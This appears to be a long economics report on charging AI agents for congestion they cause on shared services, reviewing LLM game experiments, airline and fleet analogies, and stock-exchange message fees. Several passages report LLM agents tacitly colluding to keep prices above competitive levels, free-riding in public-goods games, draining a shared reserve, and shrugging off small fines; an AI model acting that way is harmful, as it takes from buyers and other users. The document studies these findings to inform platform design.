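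Agents that saw a short summary of their own regret, which is how much more they could have earned with the best route in that round, came closer to equilibrium than people in an earlier experiment, who averaged 14.8 on the bridge. The same model stayed far from equilibrium when it saw a full transcript of payoffs and everyone's choices.

With the transcript, fewer than five agents used the bridge on average, so a toll would have had little traffic to remove. The remaining agents switched back and forth between the other two routes in large numbers, much as Ezaki and colleagues' agents did, and a toll on the bridge would not stop that. Giving agents a short record of what they paid and what the best choice would have cost them might do more to make a platform's charges work than fine-tuning the price.

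### Cooperation, free-riding and the size of the group

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to study a Cournot game, which is close to the request-rate example. In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and each extra unit lowers the price for all. If an agent produces *x* and total production is *X*, its payoff is *b*·*x* − *x*·*X*, where *b* is a constant. An agent's gain from a shared service that slows as total use rises has the same form. With two agents and *b* = 15, the Nash equilibrium is 5 units each, for a payoff of 25 each. The agents would do best together at 3.75 units each, for a payoff of about 28 each.

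When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their immediate payoff, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium, as the theory assumes. When the prompt instead covered many rounds and explained that both sides could gain, one agent cut its production from 5 to 4, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round without any charge. This is limited evidence that the agents are disposed to cooperate, because the prompts encouraged cooperation. In a second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt told them outright to bid low, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them.

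The cooperation also faded as the last round approached, and agents that valued production very differently returned to selfish play. When several agents saw only the total and not what each agent had done, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. Agents on a large shared service are usually in that position, because they can see how slow the service is but not who is slowing it. A designer should not count on cooperation between two agents to carry over to thousands.

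Models that reason more may cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game between January and March 2025. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the agents shared it equally. With all seven in one group, each token contributed returns 0.23 to the agent that gave it and 1.37 to the other six combined. A payoff maximiser would therefore give nothing, and a Pigouvian subsidy would pay the giver the 1.37 per token that goes to the others.

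Older chat models gave generously. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in the original experiment, and GPT-4o averaged 13.7. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4, and 69% of its choices were to give five tokens or fewer. One explanation it generated for contributing nothing was that there was no enforcement. Such selfish behaviour is bad for a group without a charge, but it is the behaviour Pigou's remedy was designed to correct.

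Still, reasoning models do not reliably maximise their own payoffs. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini gave a steady 9 to 11 tokens, although Lu and colleagues had found it almost perfectly selfish in one-off games. The difference could come from repetition, the option of sanctions in this game or the wording.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. One of their motivating examples is a service with a request limit shared by many AI assistants, where heavy use by each slows all of them. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to favour either the group or the user. The same models then turned the strategies into short programs. The programs could play without further calls to the models, so groups could be as large as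 256.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of others who earned more. In a public-goods game with groups of 4, 40% of the users ended up with group-minded instructions, and welfare was 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. Welfare fell similarly in a game about a renewable resource, from 91% to 15%.

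This only appears to conflict with the results of Huynh and colleagues, who found in a similar simulation that, at moderate and high risk, a larger population favoured the model that paid its fair share. They enlarged only the pool of agents that copied one another and kept each game at six players. Willis and colleagues enlarged the game itself, which reduces each agent's effect on the others' behaviour and its own share of the benefit.

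The simulation also suggests that a charge could work through owners. In the public-goods game with 64 players, withholding a contribution raises a user's payoff by 0.97 and reduces the others' combined payoff by 1.97. A charge of 1.97 would turn the user's gain into a loss of 1, so users who copied the most successful setups would move towards instructions that favour the group. The models would not need to understand the charge. Willis and colleagues did not test this, and real owners may compare results much less often than simulated owners do.

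### Agents that neglect their own future

A Pigouvian charge covers the harm an agent does to others and relies on the agent to protect its own interests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in July 2026 that language model agents may fail to do so. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as households that generate electricity by day and need more at night than they can store. They could draw the difference from a shared reserve, which refills fastest when half full. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The instructions did not mention cooperation.

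The agents together needed 11 units from the reserve each round. When it could refill by at least that much, all three models kept it healthy. When it could refill by at most 9.2, they requested an average of 1.2 times what it could refill in the early rounds, although they could have switched off some of their demand. The reserve fell below half full by rounds 5 to 7, and the agents then had to rely more on a costly backup supply.

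Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish optimisers would preserve the reserve if they valued a unit of service next round at 95% of one now. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the worst of the models did. The agents behaved like impatient optimisers, which damaged their own later supply as well as everyone else's.

The standard Pigouvian charge is too small for impatient agents. Suppose a withdrawal now reduces the group's later service by 1 unit, spread evenly over four agents. The charge is 0.75, because the agent loses the other 0.25. If the agent ignores its own later loss, the charge would have to be 1. This difference is negligible in a large population, where each agent bears a tiny share of the loss. Impatience still matters if the agent is charged long after the withdrawal, so the designer should charge immediately.

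### How much depends on the wording

An agent's response to a charge it receives as text also depends on how the charge is phrased. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, October 2026) measured how much a sentence with no effect on payoffs can change a model's choice. It covered seven models, including GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3. In one game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. At the Nash equilibrium each player takes about 18, while the group does best when each takes 11.5.

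Agents were more likely to make a choice when it was pre-filled, although they were free to change it. This happened even when the choice was 26, which no sensible strategy recommends. The wording often mattered more than the model, and the same model could follow the suggestion strongly with one wording and almost ignore it with another. Phrases that stressed the agent's freedom to choose weakened the effect.

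A platform could exploit this by suggesting a socially efficient level of use, which costs nothing and requires no billing. But the effect of suggesting 11, close to the group's best outcome, varied widely between models, and suggesting 18, the selfish choice, had the strongest average effect. The models also had to answer without any reasoning, so agents that think before they act may follow suggestions less. An experiment with charges should test several phrasings of the same price, because a weak response to one phrasing may be due more to the wording than to the price.

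### Direct tests of fines and sanctions

Only a few experiments have imposed costs on language model agents for their actions, and none of those below set the cost equal to the harm. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether language models follow rules because of penalties, social norms or acceptance of the authority behind the rules.

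In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents could choose each round to join a group whose members reward and punish one another. Each punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the recipient. Almost all the copies of Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o joined and contributed well, while o1-mini joined only 28% of the time. Because the agents chose their own group, cooperative models may simply have preferred the one with sanctions, so the result does not establish that sanctions made the difference. The agents also hardly ever punished. People in the original experiment used more punishments than rewards, whereas GPT-4o used only rewards.

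*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares games with and without punishment more directly. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, whereas language model agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens less, depending on the model's size.

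This is the strongest evidence that a penalty may have no effect, but the penalties often fell on the wrong agents. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor from the start, regardless of what had happened before. A payoff maximiser that expected to be punished for contributing would also contribute less. A charge set by a platform would at least fall on the right behaviour.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested an outside authority, a language model "warden" that could fine two or three other models setting prices in a market. The fines generally had little effect on prices, and with some instructions they brought no improvement. But they were only a few per cent of profits, and an agent that earns far more by keeping prices high has good reason to pay a small fine and carry on. The paper mentions a larger improvement in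 a concurrent study of a Cournot market, although profits there also stayed above the competitive level.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026) describes a simulated society in which most sanctioned agents committed another crime, typically within one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty, so the sanction was in effect a reward. The paper concludes that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on what happens to the agent, and that courts, liability and regulation can still act on the owners.

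*LLM Economist* (2025) comes closest to testing an actual tax. In it, a language model acting as planner sets tax rates for a population of simulated workers. Each worker sees its pre-tax income and adjusts how much it works, and the planner revises the rates after each simulated tax year. However, the workers try to maximise a utility function that combines consumption with how well the tax policy suits their character. Their response to tax is therefore not good evidence of how an agent instructed only to finish a task would respond.

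### Could a price displace a norm?

A charge might even increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in a 2000 study that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres began fining them for it. Parents apparently took the fine as a price that entitled them to be late. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* also cites later work by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showing that a weak financial incentive can displace a person's own motivation to follow a norm.

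Many of the models above show restraint without being paid for it, and a charge could displace that restraint. Suppose agents in the request-rate example fully account for the delay they cause others. With no charge, they use the service at the optimal level of 1/3. If the platform then charges them one-fifth of the harm and they conclude that paying it is all they owe, use rises to 1/2.2, or about 0.45. With a charge for the full harm, use would stay at 1/3 even if their voluntary restraint disappeared completely. The danger is greatest with small charges, which a cautious designer might well start with.

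No experiment described here demonstrates this effect in a language model. The fall in contributions when punishment became available is consistent with it, but badly aimed punishment explains the fall equally well. Huynh and colleagues showed that one sentence about cash can end Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions when the risk is zero, but that sentence told the agent to care about nothing else, which a price does not do. There is also some evidence against the effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that offered rewards, made threats or appealed to interest in the task all raised the motivation that models reported. However, the models were reporting on single tasks, not choosing between a norm and a price.

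A simple, direct test would be to give identical agents a shared service with no charge, a very small charge or the full charge, keeping the wording otherwise the same. If the agents used the service more under the small charge than with no charge, the price would have displaced the norm.

### Setting a charge for such agents

The next table shows the effect of a full Pigouvian charge of *m* per request in the request-rate example when not all agents are selfish. A cooperative agent already counts some or all of the delay it causes and treats the charge as an additional cost. An insensitive agent uses the service at the selfish level of 1/2, regardless of the charge. Net gain excludes the charge.

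| Agents | Use, no charge | Use, charged | Net gain, no charge | Net gain, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Cooperative, counting half the harm | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.160 | 0.163 |
| Cooperative, counting all the harm | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.156 |
| Half selfish, half insensitive | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| All insensitive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

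A charge calculated for payoff maximisers reduces use too much when agents are fully cooperative, because they count the harm twice. Their use falls to 0.25, and they end up worse off than with no charge. A fixed price of 1/3 would be worse still, cutting use to 0.22 and net gain to 0.148. Adjusting the charge step by step to the measured harm, as an earlier section suggested, also brings use to 0.25, because it doesn't measure how much of the harm the agents already take into account.

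The designer also cannot identify cooperative agents by their light use alone, because agents with little need for the service use it lightly too, and for them the full charge is right. To tell the two apart, the designer could reserve capacity for a small random group of agents, serve them at the same speed as before, and tell them truthfully that their requests delay nobody else. Cooperative agents should then use the service more, while agents with little need for it should not change their use. Huynh and colleagues' games with zero risk were a similar test, and they revealed a third kind of agent, which keeps to its usual amount even when that helps nobody.

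If half the agents are insensitive to the charge, it still achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement, because the selfish half cut their use to 0.25. But the agents that respond do all the cutting back. The insensitive agents' owners pay so much that they gain nothing overall, and each could gain about 0.03 by switching to an agent that responds to prices. If they don't notice this, the designer needs a limit instead of a price. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for sanctions, proposing penalties in the reward for agents that learn from rewards, and mainly restrictions on tools, memory or access for language model agents.

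Any such measurement will soon be out of date. Much of the evidence here comes from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced by newer models. Even the experiments from October 2026 mostly used small or inexpensive models rather than the strongest available. A new model, or even a new way of summarising past rounds, can change how agents respond, so a platform would have to repeat the measurement whenever a widely used agent changes.

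## What if agents belong to fleets, share a model or escape the charge?

A charge can be set at the wrong level even if agents respond to it perfectly. A charge equal to the full harm is right when many small agents decide separately and all pay the same rate. In practice, one company may run a large share of the agents, agents with different owners may run on the same model, and some agents may pay nothing. In these cases, the right charge is often less than the full harm.

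### Large fleets

A fleet is a group of agents that one owner runs with one objective. Like a member of a small group, an owner with a share *s* of all the agents bears a share *s* of the delay that its requests cause. Suppose every agent in the request-rate example belongs to one of several equal fleets, and the designer posts a fixed charge τ per request. A fleet raises its agents' use *a* until

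1 − *a* − *m* − *s*·*a* − τ = 0.

The term *s*·*a* is the extra delay that the fleet causes itself. All the fleets make the same choice, so *a* = *m* and use settles at (1 − τ)/(2 + *s*). The charge that brings use to the optimal 1/3 is therefore (1 − *s*)/3. The net gain in the table excludes the charge.

| Number of equal fleets | Right charge | Net gain, no charge | Net gain, charge of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
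| Very many | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.136 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.148 |

With two fleets, the full charge does no better than no charge. Use is 0.40 without the charge and 0.27 with it, which are equally far above and below the optimum of 1/3. With a single fleet, the charge does harm because the owner would have chosen the optimum without it.

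Fleets make a bigger difference where delay rises steeply. Suppose two companies each direct half the cars in the two-road example where travel time grows with the tenth power of traffic. Without a toll, they send 84% of the cars down the congestible road, and the average trip takes 0.30 hours. Independent drivers would average an hour, and the optimum is 0.28 hours. The right toll for independent drivers, 0.91 hours, would lengthen the companies' average trip to 0.35 hours.

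The designer can correct for fleets without knowing their sizes by dividing the revenue equally among all agents. A fleet with a share *s* of the agents then gets back a share *s* of whatever it pays, so a charge of 1/3 per request costs it a net (1 − *s*)/3, which is the right amount. This also works for fleets of different sizes, as long as the agents are alike. But software agents cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could register idle ones to collect more refunds.

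However, agents with the same owner may not share an objective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose agents share a daily pool of credits for calling an outside service. If each agent pursues only its own task, together they can exhaust the pool. Such agents ignore the delay they cause one another, as agents with different owners would, so the right charge is still 1/3.

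### Airlines at crowded airports

Economists have debated the same question about airlines since the 1990s. Unlike a driver, an airline that adds a flight at a busy airport also delays its own other flights. In *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power*, Brueckner (2002) shows that a monopoly airline accounts for all the congestion it causes, so it needs no congestion toll. If several airlines each treat the others' schedules as fixed, each counts only the delay to its own flights.

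*Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* (Brueckner and Van Dender, 2007) works out the resulting tolls. Two equal airlines should each pay half the marginal damage of a flight. If one airline has 80% of the flights, it should pay 20% of the marginal damage per flight and its rival should pay 80%. In a lecture, *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, Brueckner calls lower tolls for larger airlines "a political non-starter". A platform would probably have similar trouble justifying the lowest price for its largest customer.

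The economist Joseph Daniel objected that a dominant airline has little reason to hold back if small airlines fill the gap. Brueckner and Van Dender prove that Daniel is right when passengers see all airlines' seats as interchangeable. Small airlines then replace every flight the dominant one cancels, so it gains nothing by cancelling and should pay the full toll. In the request-rate example, if one fleet has half the agents and the rest are independent, the independent agents replace only a third of the requests that the fleet gives up. A fleet that foresees this should pay 2/9 per request, between the 1/6 for a fleet that doesn't foresee it and the full charge of 1/3.

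The evidence on what airlines do is mixed. Brueckner's 2002 paper and a larger study by Mayer and Sinai, covering more than 250 airports, found shorter delays where one airline dominates, although the effect in the larger study was modest. *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports* finds that busy periods last longer and delays are shorter when the main airline has a larger share of flights, as expected if it spreads out its schedule to avoid delaying its own flights. Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, compared minute-by-minute traffic at 27 large US airports with a queueing model. According to Brueckner and Van Dender, that study found signs at only a few airports that the dominant airline takes its self-imposed delays into account.

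Economists also disagree about how much would be lost by charging the full congestion fee to airlines that count their own delays. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, call this a costly mistake, though they estimate that congestion fees would bring large gains whether or not airlines count their own delays. Brueckner and Van Dender cite work by Morrison and Winston that puts the loss fairly low.

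With two fleets, charging too little is worse than charging too much in both of the examples above. Charging the full 1/3 when each company coordinates its own agents loses 0.007 per agent relative to the optimum, while charging only 1/6 when the agents act separately loses 0.010. On the steep road, the two losses are 0.07 and 0.29 hours. A designer who cannot tell whether two large companies coordinate their agents should therefore lean towards the full charge, though with a single dominant company, charging too much can be the worse mistake.

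### Charges that a fleet can push down

An earlier section recommended tying the charge to current load where delay rises steeply. A large fleet, unlike a small agent, can lower its own price under such a charge by using the service less. Brueckner and Verhoef (2009), in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, show that airlines that understand the toll formula will cut their flights below the optimum if congestion costs rise at an increasing rate. An airline could learn the formula by watching the toll change, or the law might require the regulator to publish it.

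The effect can be large enough to make the toll counterproductive. Suppose each of the two companies on the steep road pays, per car, for the delay that car causes the other company, and both know the formula. They send only 70% of the cars down the congestible road instead of the optimal 79%. The average trip then takes 0.32 hours, slightly longer than with no toll.

Brueckner and Verhoef propose billing each airline for the total congestion cost its flights add for the other airline. An airline that knows this rule and exploits it fully still chooses the optimal number of flights, because the bill works like a difference reward. An equal refund per agent also works if the agents are alike, because at the optimum every fleet then gets back as much as it pays and has no reason to push the price up or down.

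Tradable slots remove the need to charge different airlines different prices. Brueckner shows that if the airport gives airlines a fixed number of slots and lets them trade, the result is efficient even when one airline is much larger. Buying a slot from another airline leaves total traffic unchanged, so the buyer can ignore the delay its flights impose on one another, and every airline faces the same price. In the request-rate example, the designer would give each agent a tradable allowance of 1/3. This works only if the designer knows the right total and no fleet is large enough to move the price of an allowance.

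### Separate owners, one model

Agents with different owners can also behave like a fleet if they run on the same model. An agent's best reply is its best choice when the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. But if thousands of copies of one model receive similar instructions and information, whatever leads one copy to use the service heavily will probably lead the others to do the same.

An agent that took this into account might instead ask what would happen if every copy acted as it does. The economist John Roemer calls the result a Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action it would want all of them to take. Douglas Hofstadter proposed much the same idea in 1983 and called it superrationality. The idea assumes that the players reason identically, and *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) points out that this can be literally true of AI agents that share source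 code.

In the request-rate example, a Kantian agent solves the planner's problem and chooses a rate of 1/3 without any charge. A posted charge of 1/3 would cut that rate to 2/9, as it would for a single fleet. If the agent expected an equal share of the revenue back, the charge would not change its rate.

Sharing a model does not by itself make agents reason this way. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, agents that all used ordinary Q-learning ended up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Kant-Q version, an agent updates its estimate of an action's value only after steps in which all agents took the same action. It therefore never learns what it could gain by exploiting the others, but it does learn which action is best when all agents take it.

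Kant-Q learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery, groups of up to 200 Kant-Q agents took equal catches and sustained the fish stock. But each agent has to be told whether all the others matched its action. If 200 agents chose at random between two actions, they would all match about once in 10⁶⁰ steps, so large groups have to coordinate which actions they try. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kantian agents are also vulnerable to defectors.

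Having every agent take the same action also doesn't help when they need to spread out. Ezaki and colleagues' GPT agents crowded onto one of two identical roads, and a Kantian rule that picks one road for everybody would do no better. The agents would need a shared rule that involves chance, such as each tossing a coin to choose a road.

An instruction may be enough to make language model agents reason in this way. Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in 2026 with a game in which agents share limited computing resources. Some agents had prompts to maximise their own payoff, and others to consider what would happen if everyone acted by the same rule. The agents could reproduce Kantian reasoning "with several qualifications". The results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and in some cases weaker models appeared to do better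 than stronger ones. Lowering a charge because agents have such a prompt would be risky, especially since Montero-Porras and colleagues found that wording alone can change models' choices in similar games.

Sharing a model also raises the cost of mistakes. Suppose agents in the request-rate example aim for 1/3 but typically miss by 0.1. If their errors are independent, the errors cancel out in the average and add about 0.005 to each agent's cost. If all the agents err in the same direction at once, the whole service speeds up or slows down, and the added cost is 0.015. A steeper delay curve would widen the gap.

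### Collusion between pricing agents

Agents can also restrain themselves because they expect others to retaliate if they don't. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026), two language model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of cooperating, and could communicate with its rival only through prices.

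In 21 runs with each of two prompts, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. One prompt stressed profit a second time, and with it the two firms' combined profits came close to those of a monopolist that owned both. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that a lower price usually brings more sales. These runs used GPT-4, but Fish and colleagues found that the results still hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

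The agents' attempts to avoid a price war seem to be part of the cause. When Fish and colleagues restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, which is how economists expect firms to sustain collusion.

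Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found similar behaviour when GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two firms, output sometimes fell to half the Nash level, and prices sometimes reached twice the Nash price. With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above Nash. The four larger firms restricted their output, while the smallest produced more than its Nash output and could earn over twice its Nash profit.

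Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back strategically and did not simply fail to optimise. Part of their evidence is that the agents nearly always invested the right amount, but this is weak support because that amount was always the maximum allowed. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 found the Nash output in all six runs against an opponent that either stayed at the Nash output or always played its best reply. When the two largest of the five firms had to play best replies, prices returned almost to the Nash level.

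How such restraint affects a Pigouvian charge depends on who loses from it. If agents only slow one another down, tacit restraint moves use towards the optimum, and the full charge then cuts use too far, as it does with a single fleet. If the agents sell something, restraint also leaves buyers with less. Suppose a good costs nothing to make and sells for 1 − *Q* when total output is *Q*, and each unit does 0.4 of harm to outsiders. The best output is then 0.6. Welfare in the table is the good's value to buyers minus the harm.

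| Sellers | Output, no charge | Welfare, no charge | Output, charge of 0.4 | Welfare, charge of 0.4 | Right charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competitors | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.40 |
| Two at the Nash equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.178 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.10 |
| Two that collude | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.135 | −0.20 |

Colluding sellers already produce too little, so the right "charge" is a subsidy of 0.2, although each unit does as much harm as before. Subsidising a cartel would be hard to defend, and it makes more sense to use separate instruments for the harm and the collusion. Silva and Verhoef show in *Optimal pricing of flights and passengers at congested airports* that a toll per flight should address congestion and a separate payment per passenger should address market power. A platform could likewise charge for load and leave collusion to competition law.

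All these experiments involve small groups of sellers. The price increase was smaller with five firms than with two, and collusion among thousands of independent agents seems much less likely. Collusion could still arise if a few large companies set most of the prices.

### When some agents pay nothing

Even if most agents hold back, a few may not, because they are outside the designer's reach or have found a way to avoid the charge. Carmona and colleagues' price of instability measures the temptation to defect as the gain an agent gets from defecting alone (1/18 in the request-rate example). They prove that it is at least a constant times the average squared harm that the planner's rule takes into account and a selfish agent ignores, so the temptation is largest where a correction matters most. But even when the price of instability is close to zero, the equilibrium that results if every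 agent defects can be far worse than the optimum.

In a *p*-partial mean field game, a fraction *p* of the population plays selfishly, while the rest follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. In the request-rate example, the agents following the rule stay at 1/3 and each selfish agent chooses 1 − *m*.

| Share of defectors | Average use | Defector's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
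| Almost none | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.154 | 0.130 |
| 75% | 0.48 | 0.137 | 0.119 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.125 | – |

Defectors benefit from the followers' restraint, and they do best when they are rare. Carmona and colleagues prove that if crowding raises costs (the Lasry–Lions condition), each *p* has a single equilibrium and costs change continuously with *p*. There is therefore a threshold, here about 37%, below which defectors do better than they would if everyone cooperated. Followers are better off than in the fully selfish equilibrium as long as fewer than 60% of agents defect, but each could always gain by defecting. Kantian agents in a mixed population are in the followers' position. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents instructed to respect a shared resource soon lose out to those that take more, and concludes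 that all parties need common, enforced rules.

A charge that applies to only some agents has a similar weakness. Suppose half the agents pay τ per request and the other half pay nothing. As the charged agents cut back, the service speeds up and the uncharged agents use it more. With a charge of 2/3, the charged agents stop using the service and the uncharged ones use 2/3 each. The average net gain is then 1/9, less than the 1/8 with no charge. Average use is exactly 1/3, so an operator who monitored only the load would wrongly conclude that the charge had worked.

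The best charge is 2/7, which leaves average use at 3/7 and gives an average gain of 1/7. This charge is lower than the harm per request, 3/7, because uncharged agents replace a third of the requests that charged agents give up. The formula from the section on unmetered channels gives the same answer: 3/7 − (1/3) × 3/7 = 2/7. The original charge of 1/3 does almost as well, so the main danger is raising the charge to make up for the agents that don't pay.

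| Share of agents charged | Best charge | Average net gain | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.323 | 0.161 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.286 | 0.143 | 43% |
| 25% | 0.267 | 0.133 | 20% |

Coverage is also hard to maintain, because agents gain by escaping the charge. With half the agents charged 2/7, an agent that pays nets 0.041, while one that doesn't nets 0.163. If the designer returns the revenue only to the agents that pay, they net 0.122 each. Escaping the charge then means losing the refund, which cuts the gain from escaping by two-thirds.

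## What happened where automated agents were charged for the load they cause?

Stock exchanges, blockchains and websites have all charged for the load that profit-seeking software places on them. Most of this software is simpler than a language model agent, but its owners watch their costs closely. The cases therefore test whether designers charged for the right thing and whether traders and crawler operators found ways around the charge.

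### Canada's fee on stock market messages

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share. A limit order adds an offer at a stated price, and a market order trades immediately with an offer already on the list. Many high-frequency traders are market makers, which offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread. When news arrives, a market maker must replace its offers before someone trades at the old price, so it sends many messages for every trade.

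*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) identifies 94 message-intensive traders who sent 82% of all messages on the Toronto exchange. On average, each sent 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades, or roughly fifty messages per trade. The regulator at the time, IIROC, had to process every message in its surveillance system but billed traders only for their trades, so these traders paid nothing for most of the load they caused.

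From 1 April 2012, IIROC divided the system's computing costs among traders by their share of messages. If those costs are *C* in a month with *M* messages in total, a trader who sends *k* messages pays

*C*·*k*/*M*.

This came to about $0.00022 per message in April. The fee per trade also rose, from roughly $0.022 to $0.055 for a typical order.

The formula charges the average cost of a message, which can be far from the harm that one more message does. Most of *C* is probably fixed within a month, so an extra message adds little to the total and lowers everyone else's bill. The price also rises when traffic falls, whereas a congestion charge would fall. If traders send 30% fewer messages, each remaining message costs 43% more. IIROC has since merged into a new regulator, CIRO, which has kept the formula. The fee schedule in CIRO's *Integrated Fee Model* (2025) still includes a message processing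 fee, and a 2026 draft of CIRO's rules allocates surveillance computing costs by number of messages.

Malinova and colleagues compared 248 stocks in March and April 2012, allowing for changes in market volatility. The message-intensive traders sent about 31% fewer messages after the fee began. This drop is surprisingly large, because the exchange paid a trader at least $0.62 when a typical limit order was filled, enough to cover the fee on about 2,800 messages. They suggest that uncertainty played a part. Traders learned the price only after the month ended, and they could predict it only by guessing how many messages everyone else would send.

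The fee also made trading more expensive. Market makers updated their offers less often, which made it easier for others to trade with them at outdated prices, so the market makers widened their spreads to compensate. Spreads rose by 9% across the market, but those who supplied the offers kept less of the spread than before because prices moved against them more after each trade.

The study's results for retail investors differ between versions. In the 2013 version, they paid no more for their market orders. An earlier version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), reports that spreads rose by 9% for retail investors and 13% across the market, and that trading costs rose by almost 29% for institutions that used orders for immediate execution. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) cites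 a 2018 version in which retail traders again paid significantly more, so the finding that they paid no more looks unreliable.

The fee affected large investors differently. Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million institutional trades between January 2012 and June 2013 and found that trades above about $2 million became cheaper, while smaller ones became more expensive. An institution that buys millions of dollars' worth of shares splits the purchase into many small orders. High-frequency traders can detect the pattern and buy the same shares, which raises the price. After the fee, they sent about 20% fewer messages, and large trades moved prices about 15% less. The fixed part of the trading cost rose by about three basis points (0.03%), which outweighed this saving on smaller trades.

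The same message could help one trader and harm another, as well as adding load to the surveillance system. A correct charge would have equalled the harm minus the benefit of up-to-date prices, and for many messages it might have been a subsidy. IIROC was trying to recover its costs and did not attempt this calculation.

### Charging for orders that rarely lead to trades

Other exchanges tried to target wasteful messages by charging traders who send many orders for each trade they make. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) studies such a fee in Oslo and summarises research on a similar one in Italy. *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?* (Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, 2023) compares two fees at India's National Stock Exchange.

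| Fee | What traders paid for | Exemptions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 2012 | Messages beyond 70 per executed order in a month | Orders left in place for over a second; changes that improve price or volume | No significant change in trading costs |
| Italy, 2012 | Orders beyond 100 per trade in a day | None for useful orders | Spreads up 15% |
| India, 2009 | High ratio of orders to trades in derivatives | None | Fewer orders per trade; lower trading costs |
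| India, 2012 | The same, for algorithmic orders only | Orders within 1% of the last price; market makers | No change in orders per trade or trading costs |

Oslo's exchange explicitly justified its fee as the correction of an externality. High order activity, it argued, costs the sender nothing but forces everyone to invest in faster systems and more bandwidth. A trader over the limit paid

0.05 × (counted messages − 70 × executed orders)

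in Norwegian kroner. This is still a poor measure of load. A trader with 1,000 counted messages and 10 executed orders paid 15 kroner, while one with a million messages and 20,000 executed orders paid nothing. The formula also rewarded trading for its own sake, since one more executed order could save 3.50 kroner. The exchange limited this by ignoring executed orders worth less than 500 kroner in total.

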